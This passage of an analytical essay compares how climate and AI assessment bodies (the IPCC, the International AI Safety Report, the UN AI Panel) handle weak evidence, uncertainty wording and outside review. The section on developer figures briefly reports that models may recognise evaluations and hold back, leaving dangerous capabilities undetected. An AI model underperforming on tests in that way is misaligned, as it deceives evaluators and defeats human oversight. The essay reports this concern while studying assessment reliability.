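The dilemma also affects the people who write assessments. If they report only what conclusive studies have established, they say most about familiar harms and least about new ones, and readers may take the lack of findings as a sign of safety. The second AI Safety Report draws on robust empirical evidence for fake media and software vulnerabilities, but for risks that may come with future capabilities it has to use modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. It includes this weaker evidence and identifies its type, so it neither leaves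 out these risks nor overstates what is known about them.

Slow harms are even harder to assess than sudden ones. An incident like the one at OpenAI leaves records that investigators can examine within weeks. But according to the UN Panel, research on how AI affects human autonomy and culture consists of snapshots, such as engagement figures and case studies, that do not show how the effects add up over time. A yearly report will therefore have better evidence on recent, visible events than on slow harms.

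The dilemma may justify too much, since anyone who wants a new law can claim that waiting for proof is dangerous, and the argument works equally well for risks that turn out to be imaginary. This objection applies less to the two reports, because neither recommends early action.

The UN Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes ways to get evidence sooner. Researchers could track how systems behave after release, and governments could collect reports of serious incidents, which the EU will require from providers of high-risk systems. The September brief adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Shared reporting would help the Panel more than a faster drafting schedule, because its members can only synthesise what others have recorded.

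### Figures from developers

Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but only an AI model's developer and those it invites can access the model before release. The UN Panel notes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. The International AI Safety Report uses an asterisk to mark references published by AI companies or written largely by their staff. Eleven of the twelve language systems it lists as examples carry an asterisk.

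This dependence can bias a report in either direction, and some of the errors would occur even if every company were honest.

| Problem | Likely effect on the assessment |
|---|---|
| The model has memorised answers to public tests | Capabilities look too high |
| Tests are simpler than real work | Practical usefulness looks too high |
| Models already score almost perfectly | Further progress looks too small |
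| The model recognises a test and holds back | Dangerous capabilities look too low |
| The developer selects which results to share | Either, depending on the developer's interests |

It is not always obvious which test results serve a company's interests. High scores attract customers and investors, while evidence of danger may bring regulation, but a reputation for building something alarmingly powerful can also help a company. Developers do publish unwelcome results. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

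The same report can overstate a system's usefulness and understate its danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. An author who reduced every company figure by the same amount would correct the overstated usefulness but understate the danger even more.

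Unreleased models create a further gap in the evidence. According to the UN Panel, leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds the companies define themselves, without external verification. Independent research is likely to be scarcest on these models, so what the AI bodies know about the most dangerous systems depends mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

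## Wording of confidence and uncertainty

The IPCC gives its authors fixed terms for stating how sure they are, while the International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel on AI mostly use everyday words such as "may" and "could". Fixed terms can understate a risk if authors choose one that is too weak or readers misunderstand it. Everyday words leave readers unable to tell how strong a claim is.

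### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the two scales used in the fifth and sixth assessments.

The first scale, confidence, expresses how sound the authors judge a finding to be. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement both raise confidence, but no formula sets the level. Confidence is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a chance of about 50 percent.

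The second scale, likelihood, expresses a probability. Its seven standard terms are virtually certain (99 to 100 percent), very likely (90 to 100), likely (66 to 100), about as likely as not (33 to 66), unlikely (0 to 33), very unlikely (0 to 10) and exceptionally unlikely (0 to 1). The bands overlap, so an event with a 95 percent chance is both "very likely" and "likely". The probability can come from statistics, model runs or expert judgement. Authors who know enough to give a probability range or a full distribution should preferably do so instead of using one of these terms.

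Authors normally give a probability only where their confidence is high or very high. Where they understand a process poorly, they should give only a phrase such as "limited evidence, low agreement", without a probability or a level of confidence. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as a fact without a qualifier.

### How fixed terms can lead to caution

Because agreement counts separately from evidence, a dispute among researchers lowers a finding's rating even if one side has better data. Mastrandrea and colleagues also reserve findings with low or very low confidence for "areas of major concern", and ask authors to explain carefully why they include them. This keeps weak claims out of the reports. But research on a new danger usually starts with few studies and a lot of disagreement, so authors who want to mention it have to argue for including it. Readers may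 also take "low confidence" to mean "probably wrong", when it only means that the authors have little basis for judging the claim.

Because the bands overlap, "likely" is correct whenever "very likely" is, which makes the weaker word the safer choice. If half of a team puts the chance of some change at 75 percent and the other half at 95 percent, everyone can accept "likely", but only half can accept "very likely".

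A related problem arises with the nine experts in the earlier example, whose estimates of a harm ran from 2 to 40 percent. Five of them put the chance at 10 percent or less, so a simple majority could agree on "very unlikely", although the average estimate is 15 percent. Under a two-thirds rule, they would settle on "unlikely", which fits the average but also fits a chance of 1 percent.

However, weaker wording is not always cautious. Writing "likely" when the evidence supports "very likely" understates the probability of a harm that is already probable, while writing "unlikely" when the evidence supports "very unlikely" overstates the probability of a remote catastrophe.

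Mastrandrea and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that authors write down their own estimates before discussion. They also encouraged authors to describe the extremes of a distribution, because an improbable outcome can matter a lot if it is severe or irreversible. But this was advice, and an author team could apply the two scales correctly and still report only the middle of the distribution.

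### A sea-level range and the risk outside it

The IPCC's 2021 physical-science volume projected with medium confidence that sea level would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 in the highest-emissions scenario, compared with the 1995 to 2014 average. Since "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent, there may be up to a 34 percent chance that the rise falls outside this range. If that chance is split evenly between the two ends, the probability of a rise above 1.01 metres is up to 17 percent. A coastal city that treated 1.01 metres as the worst case would be taking a far greater risk than most engineers accept for a dam or a bridge.

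The one in six leaves out some ways in which the Antarctic ice sheet might break up quickly, because the range covers only processes understood with at least medium confidence. The 2007 range had a similar gap, but in 2021 the IPCC added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, could not be ruled out in the same scenario. It gave these figures low confidence. In 2013 it had warned less specifically that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level substantially above the likely range, by at most several tenths of a metre this century.

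The figure of 2 metres is one of what the sixth assessment calls low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, whose probability is low or not well known but whose effects could be large. The assessment introduced this category to keep severe possibilities in its summaries. Examples include the collapse of ice sheets, abrupt changes in ocean circulation and warming far above the expected range. The summary states that such outcomes are part of risk assessment, so a government can no longer claim to follow the IPCC's advice if it plans only for the likely range.

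The name "low-likelihood" is unfortunate, because the IPCC could not tell how likely a rise of 2 metres was. The name will probably lead readers to think such a rise is unlikely, which reintroduces some of the caution that the category was meant to remove. However, the figure applies only to a very-high-emissions scenario that many researchers now consider implausible, so the overall chance of such a rise is lower than the chance within that scenario.

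### Middle terms in the fifth assessment

In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted 3,191 calibrated terms in the fifth assessment's physical-science volume, excluding its introductory chapter. Of these, 1,979 expressed confidence and 1,212 expressed likelihood. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59 percent of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58 percent of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms, such as "very high confidence" and "virtually certain", never made up more than 8 percent in the summaries and the main text of the chapters. The researchers called this tone "remarkably conservative" and contrasted it with the overwhelming consensus among scientists that humans are changing the climate.

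One weakness of the count as evidence of caution is that it leaves out the IPCC's most certain findings, because authors state these as facts without a calibrated term. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and want the IPCC to give such findings their own top rating.

Second, "likely" often reflects a choice about how wide an interval to print. The IPCC's fifth assessment put the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5°C, "extremely unlikely" below 1°C and "very unlikely" above 6°C. All three statements describe one estimate, and the IPCC could have printed a wider interval and called it "very likely" on the same evidence. Frequent use of "likely" in a volume may therefore reflect a habit of presentation. A count of terms also cannot show that a "medium" confidence rating was wrong.

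The terms for confidence and uncertainty differ little in strength between parts of the volume. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues ranked them from 1 for the weakest to 5 or 6 for the strongest, and the averages for the Summary for Policymakers, the Technical Summary and the chapters all fell between 3.1 and 3.5. Governments approve only the Summary for Policymakers line by line, so their approval can hardly explain the mid-scale terms elsewhere. If these terms are too cautious, the cause is more likely to be the authors or the scale. An AI body that adopted the IPCC's scale might therefore end up with the same mid-scale terms even if governments did not approve its text.

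### How readers understand the terms

A well-chosen term can still mislead if readers give it a different meaning. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009) with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 assessment and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the words, and a second could look up the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each term. The table compares the median answers of the first two groups with those of the last two.

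| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, words only or with a table to consult | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences gave no numbers, readers interpreted the extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale and did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Individual answers also varied widely around the medians, with a quarter of participants putting "very likely" below 70 percent.

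Access to the IPCC's table of definitions helped volunteers only a little. They gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each term could cover, and these ranges fitted the definitions in about 6 percent of cases without the table and 14 percent with it. Including numbers in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's bands from 53 to 41 percent.

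Budescu and colleagues concluded that readers may underestimate the problems the IPCC describes. That holds for changes the IPCC expects, such as more frequent heat waves, which it called "very likely", but not for unlikely dangers. One of the sentences in the study called a large, abrupt change in Atlantic Ocean circulation this century "very unlikely", and a reader who gave that term its median value would have put the chance at one in three. That median may be too high, though, because the researchers had altered four sentences to balance how often each term appeared, and some of these ended up with confusing double negatives, such as a statement that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent.

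A much larger follow-up, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), confirmed the main pattern. It collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, and in every sample the public read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of participants understood "very likely" as around 70 percent. Officials who work with IPCC reports every day may interpret the terms more accurately.

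Budescu recommended that the IPCC print a numerical range beside every term and change the bands to match ordinary usage without overlapping. For example, "likely" might mean 60 to 85 percent. When his team tested such bands on British and Australian responses, about 40 percent of the answers fell within them, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's bands. The sixth assessment kept the old bands and explained them in a footnote similar to the table that had helped little in Illinois.

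### Everyday words in the AI reports

The AI bodies have no comparable scale. The executive summary and introduction of the 2026 AI Safety Report define terms such as "emerging risks" and "loss of control", but not the words they use for probability. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report does not define its hedging words anywhere, and a critique by Tucker and colleagues called for calibrated wording.

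Bengio and colleagues write that measures to manage AI risks "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent, which is an odd figure for something that had already happened many times. The wording probably misleads no one here, but they also forecast that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". In that case it matters a great deal whether they meant 60 or 95 percent.

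Like the interim report, the 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This was more informative than "could" alone, but a minister still had to guess what probability an expert meant by "likely".

The lack of a confidence scale seems to have let the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI make the same claim with different strengths in one document. The executive summary describes progress in AI as "in some areas accelerating", while the introduction states without qualification that measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities". A later chapter calls progress "potentially accelerating", next to a chart showing that one index of capabilities has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024. An official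 who read only that sentence would get a more cautious picture than one who looked at the chart. A rule requiring authors to rate the evidence for each key finding would probably have exposed the mismatch.

The Panel's ranges have a similar problem. For example, it gives a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks. In the IPCC's system, authors should explain the basis of such a range and, if possible, give the probability that the true value lies inside it. The Panel does neither. Its chart suggests that the range may combine two periods, with a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since. Task length would grow about sixfold in a year at the recent pace, compared with about three and a half times at the older one. If so, the range understates the present pace, and readers could mistake the mix of old and new rates for uncertainty about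 the present one.

A numerical estimate can still be unclear if the words around it are. The Panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters whose median estimate, it writes, puts AI's *contribution* to American productivity growth at about 1.2 percent a year by 2030. A footnote to that sentence gives 1.2 percent as the forecast for *total* productivity growth. The long-run average is close to 1 percent a year, so AI would roughly double productivity growth under the first reading and barely change it under the second.

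### Three risks in both AI reports

The table shows what the 2026 AI Safety Report and the Preliminary Report state about three risks. It separates unhedged claims, claims hedged with "may", "could" or a similar word, and comments that the evidence is limited. The entries for the AI Safety Report come from its executive summary.

| Risk | Source | Stated without a hedge | "May", "could" or similar | Evidence remains limited |
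|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Bengio and colleagues | AI can give details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions | Developers could not exclude that new models "could assist novices" | Hard to assess how far material barriers still hold attackers back |
| Biological misuse | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | AI is lowering the expertise that attackers need | Advanced abilities "may allow" novices to misuse AI in biotechnology and other fields | The extent of the risk is "poorly understood" |
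| Loss of human control | Bengio and colleagues | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving | Flawed tests "could allow" dangerous capabilities to go undetected | No comment |
| Loss of human control | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking | The gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Not among the evidence gaps it lists |
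| Effects on jobs | Bengio and colleagues | Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment | Some economists argue that automation "could" greatly reduce employment and wages | Economists disagree on the size of future effects |
| Effects on jobs | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Young American workers in exposed occupations have lost ground, while Danish data show almost no effect | AI "may" narrow skill gaps within tasks but widen them between firms and countries | Research allows no clear conclusion |

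On biological misuse, both bodies are firm about what AI can do but hedge about the harm that might follow. The phrase "could not exclude" is especially weak, because it would be true whether the chance was 1 percent or 60 percent. The IPCC similarly states that a 2-metre rise in sea level "cannot be ruled out", but it also gives a date, a scenario and a level of confidence. The AI Safety Report's summary does not indicate how many more people might become able to build a weapon, or by when.

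The statements on loss of control differ most. One body reassures readers about current systems without qualification, and the other warns without qualification about methods of control. The gap comes partly from their different definitions of loss of control. Without a confidence scale, readers also cannot tell how firmly each body holds its view, so they could miss alarm as easily as caution. The UN Panel's list of evidence gaps includes jobs and biological misuse but not loss of control. The Panel presents the list as examples only, but readers may still conclude that the evidence on control is the most settled of the three.

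The IPCC's scale might rate the findings on AI and jobs as "medium evidence, low agreement", and the International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel on AI use wording close to that. Their hedges seem justified, because studies in different countries have reached different conclusions.

### What a fixed scale would change

Without a confidence scale, the AI bodies can state a worrying finding bluntly. Their authors don't have to negotiate whether it deserves "medium" or "high" confidence, and they can't quietly weaken it by choosing the next term down. For example, the UN Panel wrote in its executive summary, with no confidence label, that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Under the IPCC's rules, its members could not have given a probability with high confidence, so the sentence would probably have been labelled "limited evidence,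 low agreement". Some members might then have wanted to move it out of the executive summary.

But the label would have told readers that the claim rests on thinner evidence than, for example, the growth in the number of AI-generated abuse images. A documented trend and a theoretical danger appear equally well supported when both are described only with "may". Some readers will discount every claim that uses the word and others will be alarmed by all of them. The experiments with the IPCC's terms give little reason to expect readers to agree on what an undefined word means.

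Fixed terms also let readers check afterwards whether a body was too cautious. If it calls 100 separate outcomes "likely", at least 66 or so should occur, and if 95 do, its wording has probably been too weak. This test doesn't work for "could", because a statement that something could happen remains true whether or not it happens. The AI Safety Report's flat statement that current systems lack the necessary capabilities is the easiest to prove wrong of the table's claims about loss of control. Writers who want to avoid visible mistakes would do better to hedge such a statement than to make it more precise.

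## Outside review and the fear of error

Authors may also weaken a claim before anyone asks them to, because they expect outside reviewers to object. It is easier to defend the claim that a danger "may" grow than the claim that it "will" grow. The same incentive continues after publication, since critics can quote an exaggeration and show that it is false, but have nothing to quote when a report leaves a danger out.

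Suppose a panel can publish a strong or a mild version of a claim, and it expects an exaggeration to hurt it nine times as much as an understatement. If the strong version has a probability *p* of being right, the expected harm is 9 × (1 − *p*) from publishing it and *p* from publishing the mild one. The panel would therefore choose the strong version only when *p* is above 90 percent. Given ten claims whose strong versions were each 80 percent likely to be right, it would publish ten mild versions, although about eight of the strong ones would have been true. A government that has to live with the danger might consider understatement the worse mistake.

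Reviewers can also make a text bolder by pointing out a risk the authors missed. The net effect depends on what reviewers ask for and which mistakes cause trouble later.

### Two hundred thousand comments

An IPCC (2024) fact sheet gives the number of comments on the sixth assessment in each of the three review rounds. Experts and governments comment together on the Synthesis Report, in only one round before its final draft.

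| Volume | First draft | Second draft | Final government round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
| Cutting emissions | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis Report | – | 6,841 | – | 6,841 |

The total of 206,478 is more than twice the 90,000 comments on the fourth assessment. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, which meant almost 75,000 replies for the physical-science volume. The numbers are high partly because almost anyone with some expertise can review. According to an IPCC (2020) page for reviewers, the organisers accept everyone who registers, except people who fail to show any relevant qualification. In May 2026 the IPCC reported "tens of thousands of comments" on the first draft of a single special report, on cities.

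When a report comes out, the IPCC also publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the replies. In the comments on the 2021 physical-science volume, the reviewer Rasmus Benestad complained that a draft did not cite several relevant reports. The published reply was "Rejected," with the explanation that a chapter assesses the literature but does not cite all of it.

Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot be among its authors and must report in writing to the governments. But the lead authors have the final say on their chapter.

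*Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments* (Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues, 2022) examines what reviewers asked for in the fourth and fifth assessments. In four chapters of the 2014 impacts volume, about half of the comments concerned the science, including complaints that authors had played down or exaggerated a cause of harm. Some reviewers asked authors to write "may" instead of "will", or objected to words such as "alarming". The researchers merged these requests into a broader category because the two people who sorted the comments disagreed too often about finer ones, so the study doesn't show how often reviewers pushed for milder wording. Mach and colleagues' catalogue of changes to the same volume's summary suggests that they did so fairly rarely, since only about 5 percent of the changes were adjustments to qualifiers.

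Palutikof and her co-authors, several of whom had helped run the assessments, also found that reviewers concentrate on the opening pages. On average, 35 percent of comments concerned the first quarter of a chapter and 61 percent the first half. Disputed subjects also attract many more comments. In the first draft of one chapter, a page and a half on geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, drew 53 comments, or about 35 per page, against a chapter average of 10. An author who has to answer that many comments has a practical reason to shorten the passage or drop it. But a specialised claim deep in a regional chapter may go almost unexamined, and the IPCC's best-known error was in such a passage.

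### The glacier that would vanish by 2035

The Asia chapter of the 2007 volume on impacts rated the likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high" if the present rate of melting continued. The next sentence gave their total area in 2035 as 100,000 square kilometres, down from 500,000.

The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) traces how this paragraph survived review. The council, an organisation of national science academies, could trace this because the IPCC had kept the reviewers' comments and the replies. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. Two of the 12 expert comments on the second draft concerned the error. David Saltz, an Israeli ecologist, pointed out the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The IPCC authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one" but did not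 change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed out that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya seemed to be growing, and listed studies. The authors replied that they had not been able to get hold of the studies and would consider them for the final version, but the claim remained.

The Indian government called the corresponding statement in the draft summary "a very drastic conclusion" and asked the authors to supply a reference or delete it. The authors removed the boxes that contained it, and RealClimate pointed out that the claim appeared in neither the Summary for Policymakers nor the Synthesis Report. India's objection may not have been the reason, since the authors were cutting the text on every region to about ten lines at the time. Whatever the reason, the mistake stayed in the chapter but not in the text that governments go through line by line.

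Reviewers did find the error, but the review failed to get it corrected. The council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully and the review editors for not making them do so. It also faulted the authors for not properly checking the WWF report behind the claim. More comments would not have helped and might have made things worse, because authors with thousands of replies to write would have had less time for the two comments that mattered.

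In January 2010, the IPCC admitted that it had not applied its own standards of evidence to a passage on Himalayan glaciers published almost three years earlier. The error took up one paragraph in a volume of more than 900 pages (Raloff, *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*). By March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair had asked the academies to examine the whole organisation. According to Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes*, the glacier passage was the main cause of the inquiry. The inquiry had a $950,000 contract, a committee of twelve and contributions from more than 400 people. Harold Shapiro, who chaired the committee, said the errors "did dent the credibility of the process" (Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*).

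The same 2007 assessment left rapid ice flow out of its range for sea-level rise. That omission affected every coast in the world, yet it led to a critical article in *Science* and no inquiry. The two cases are not quite alike, because the assessment disclosed the omission, while the glacier claim was false. The glacier story also broke soon after someone leaked emails between climate scientists, when people who doubted climate change were looking for more evidence against the scientists. Even so, an IPCC author who compared the two episodes would conclude that exaggeration is more dangerous than understatement.

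### What the IPCC changed

The InterAcademy Council's criticisms of the text were mostly about overstatement. It found that the impacts summary expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them. Some of these statements were vague and hard to refute, which made it easier to attach "high confidence" to them. This is good evidence that authors protect themselves with vagueness, although here the vagueness made weak claims look solid. The council recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, which rules out false precision but also makes it harder to put a number on a poorly understood danger.

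The council wanted review editors to use their authority fully and to give authors a short written summary of the most significant issues. Authors would then respond in detail to those issues, briefly to other substantive comments and not at all to editorial ones. The council also noted that the review process was not truly independent, because the co-chairs responsible for a volume choose its review editors.

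Governments adopted some of the council's recommendations. In May 2011 they approved a procedure for handling errors, and that November the IPCC (2011) revised its rules on the transparency, quality and efficiency of review. Governments also tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and created an executive committee to make decisions between sessions. But authors still answer every comment, so the work the council wanted to reduce has more than doubled.

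The IPCC's error procedure treats the two kinds of mistake differently. Anyone can report an alleged error to the secretariat. If the authors deny it, two successive groups may examine the case, the second including at least three experts who did not work on the chapter. If the dispute remains, the IPCC publishes a "contested erratum" explaining it. The procedure covers only errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided at the time. Nobody may use it to challenge the authors' judgement, or to propose studies they did not cite unless those studies bear directly on a factual error. For example, a false date for the disappearance of a glacier qualifies, but a range that openly leaves out a poorly understood danger almost certainly does not.

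It is hard to tell whether the scandal made the IPCC more cautious. The middling terms that Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted in the 2013 physical-science volume would be consistent with that, but the researchers did not count the terms in the 2007 volume, so their study can't show whether the wording changed. The IPCC became bolder about sea level after 2010, so fear of error evidently did not stop authors from including an alarming possibility when they could label it as uncertain.

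### Who reviews the AI Safety Report

The second AI Safety Report had a much smaller review than an IPCC volume. Besides the government nominees and the 18 companies, Bengio and colleagues list 24 senior advisers, about 30 civil-society organisations and some 70 informal reviewers. The advisers disagree strongly. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have warned that people could lose control of AI, whereas Arvind Narayanan, like Kapoor, one of the report's writers, expects it to spread slowly. A draft sent to all of them should draw objections from both sides.

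Some reviewers have ties to the writers. At least five of the civil-society organisations, among them the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ someone who helped write the report. The IPCC has a similar overlap. Palutikof and colleagues found that around a fifth of the expert reviewers of its physical-science volumes had another role in the same assessment.

The bigger difference is that outsiders can see less of the AI Safety Report's review than of the IPCC's. Bengio's team publishes the names of the reviewing organisations, but its account of the process doesn't mention published comments, a record of replies or anyone like a review editor. If an oil company's scientist asks the IPCC to soften a sentence, anyone can later look up the request and the answer. Readers of the AI Safety Report have no comparable way to check whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI asked for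 a milder sentence and got it, or whether the writers wrongly refused a correction that a company asked for.

An inquiry into a serious error in an AI report would have the same difficulty. The academies could show that two reviewers had caught the glacier mistake, which moved the blame from the reviewers to the people who had ignored them. Without a record of reviewers' comments, critics could only guess at what had gone wrong, and the whole process would come under suspicion.

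### Publication before consultation

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left outside scrutiny until after its Preliminary Report. In that report, the Panel promises "structured consultations" and close engagement with other scientists. It lists two concrete steps, thematic briefs and attention to the outcomes of the Global Dialogue, and neither is a review of a draft. The United Nations describes consultation with outside experts as informal and optional. Oweke notes that the co-chairs and vice-chairs still have to work out procedures, including the review of drafts.

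The UN Panel's schedule limits how much outside review it can arrange. The IPCC's first two review rounds together normally take at least 16 weeks, nearly as long as the Panel had for its entire Preliminary Report. The Panel could fit in one eight-week round before its comprehensive report is due in May 2027 if its members had a complete draft by about February, but it would not have time for a second.

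In the meantime, critics such as Tucker and colleagues have reviewed the Panel's work in public. A single outside reader might have caught some of the errors in the Preliminary Report, such as citing an article on school laptops as evidence about AI. None of them caused a scandal, perhaps because no opponent of the Panel had a use for them.

The loss-of-control brief of September 2026 shows why light review is attractive. Several rounds of comments from companies and governments would have delayed the brief and might have weakened its language. But Oweke points out that such briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Panel's boldest claims may therefore be its least examined, and some of them concern the conduct of companies that have the means and motive to dispute them.

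A mistake in one of those claims could harm the Panel more than the glacier error harmed the IPCC. By 2010 the IPCC was more than twenty years old, had shared a Nobel Peace Prize and had governments that wanted it to continue. The Panel is in its first year, and a mistake could lead to heavier procedure or, worse, the loss of its mandate in the 2027 review. Members who are aware of this may well become more careful in the first comprehensive report, before any error has occurred.

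A single mistake is less of a threat to the AI Safety Report, because its writers can correct it in the next key update and no assembly votes on whether the report continues. Its host government could still demand longer reviews after an embarrassing error, and these would be hard to fit into a yearly schedule.

Both AI bodies could borrow the lighter review process that the academies designed for the IPCC. An editor who had not written the text would list the most serious objections, and the authors would publish an answer to each. That would take weeks rather than months, and the published answers would also show when a company or government had asked for softer wording. Under this process, the editor would have had to decide whether Fowler's studies of growing glaciers belonged on the list.

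## Whether the finished reports have been too cautious

Pressures toward caution may not make a finished report too cautious. A reviewer who points out a missed danger may offset a delegate who wants milder wording, and a slow procedure does little harm if the subject changes slowly. To find out whether a body has been too cautious, we have to compare its finished statements with what happened afterwards.

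### What a fair test needs

A statement is testable if it has a date, it could turn out wrong, and somebody later measures the same thing under similar conditions. An error counts as caution only if the evidence at the time already supported a stronger claim.

Many projections are also conditional. Climate scientists estimate how much the planet will warm if emissions follow a certain path. If emissions turn out lower, the planet can warm less than projected even though the scientists understood the climate correctly. The choice of which statements to check matters too, because anyone who looks only for claims that proved too cautious will find some.

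### Sea level

The best-known argument that the IPCC leans toward caution comes from Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They argue that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because norms of restraint and dispassion lead them to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They distinguish this from a plain fear of being wrong, which would keep projections near the middle but still produce errors in both directions. They found that the IPCC's errors were mostly underestimates.

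Brysse's co-authors, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer, had already criticised the IPCC's 2007 treatment of ice sheets, which is one of the article's two main examples. The article also relies on other researchers' comparisons, the strongest of which concern sea level.

| IPCC assessment | Projected rise | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Almost 8 cm over 30 years | 9 cm |
| 2001 | Less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year, 1993 to 2006 |
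| 2001 and 2007 | 2 mm a year | 3.2 mm a year, up to 2011 |

The second row comes from a 2007 comparison by Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his colleagues, which Brysse and colleagues describe. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave extended it in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (2012) and concluded that the IPCC's projections of future sea level may also be too low. The figures in the last row are from the Potsdam Institute's *Projected sea-level rise may be underestimated* (2012). Rahmstorf's team thought a temporary burst of ice from Greenland or Antarctica was unlikely to explain the gap between projections and observations, because sea-level rise correlated well with global temperature.

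Thirty years of satellite data make the gap look smaller. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that two Tulane researchers, Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf, found the 1996 projection remarkably accurate when they compared it with the satellite record. Sea level has risen by an average of about 3.2 mm a year since the early 1990s, and the rate has doubled over that time. If the rate climbed steadily, it started at about 2.1 mm a year and averaged about 2.6 mm between 1993 and 2006, well below the 3.3 mm that Rahmstorf's team used. The 2001 projection was still too low for those years, but by less than it seemed in 2007.

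The 1996 projection was also partly right by luck. It underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, yet the total was only about 1 cm too low, so the IPCC must have overestimated something else by roughly 1 cm. The error in the ice sheet estimate was therefore there from the start, and it matters more as ice sheets contribute more of the rise.

### Temperature

In 2007 Rahmstorf's team found that the world had warmed by 0.33°C in the 16 years since 1990, in the upper part of the IPCC's range. This looked like mild evidence that the IPCC had been too cautious about temperature as well as sea level. Five years later the same comparison, corrected for El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, showed warming of 0.16°C per decade, close to the IPCC's best estimates. With more data, the temperature projections no longer looked too cautious, but the sea level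 projections still did.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues ran a broader test in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They compared 17 projections of global temperature with measurements from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. Fourteen of the projections came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the IPCC's assessments of 1990, 1996 and 2001. A projection counted as consistent with the measurements if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, including all three from the IPCC. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

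Some of these projections failed only because their authors had guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate that error from errors in the physics, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming each model and the real climate produced per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors. They scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

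implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling CO2 adds 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so if the temperature rises 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming from a doubling is 1.85°C. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. Two of the other three were too sensitive to forcing, and one was not sensitive enough.

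We would expect scientists without a bias in either direction to miss on both sides. But most of these models came from small teams that never had to negotiate a text, so the comparison tests climate science more than the IPCC's procedures. It also makes the models' warming trends look about 7 percent too high, because the models report air temperature everywhere while the measurements use water temperature over the oceans. The researchers left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

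### Where the IPCC's lean is shown

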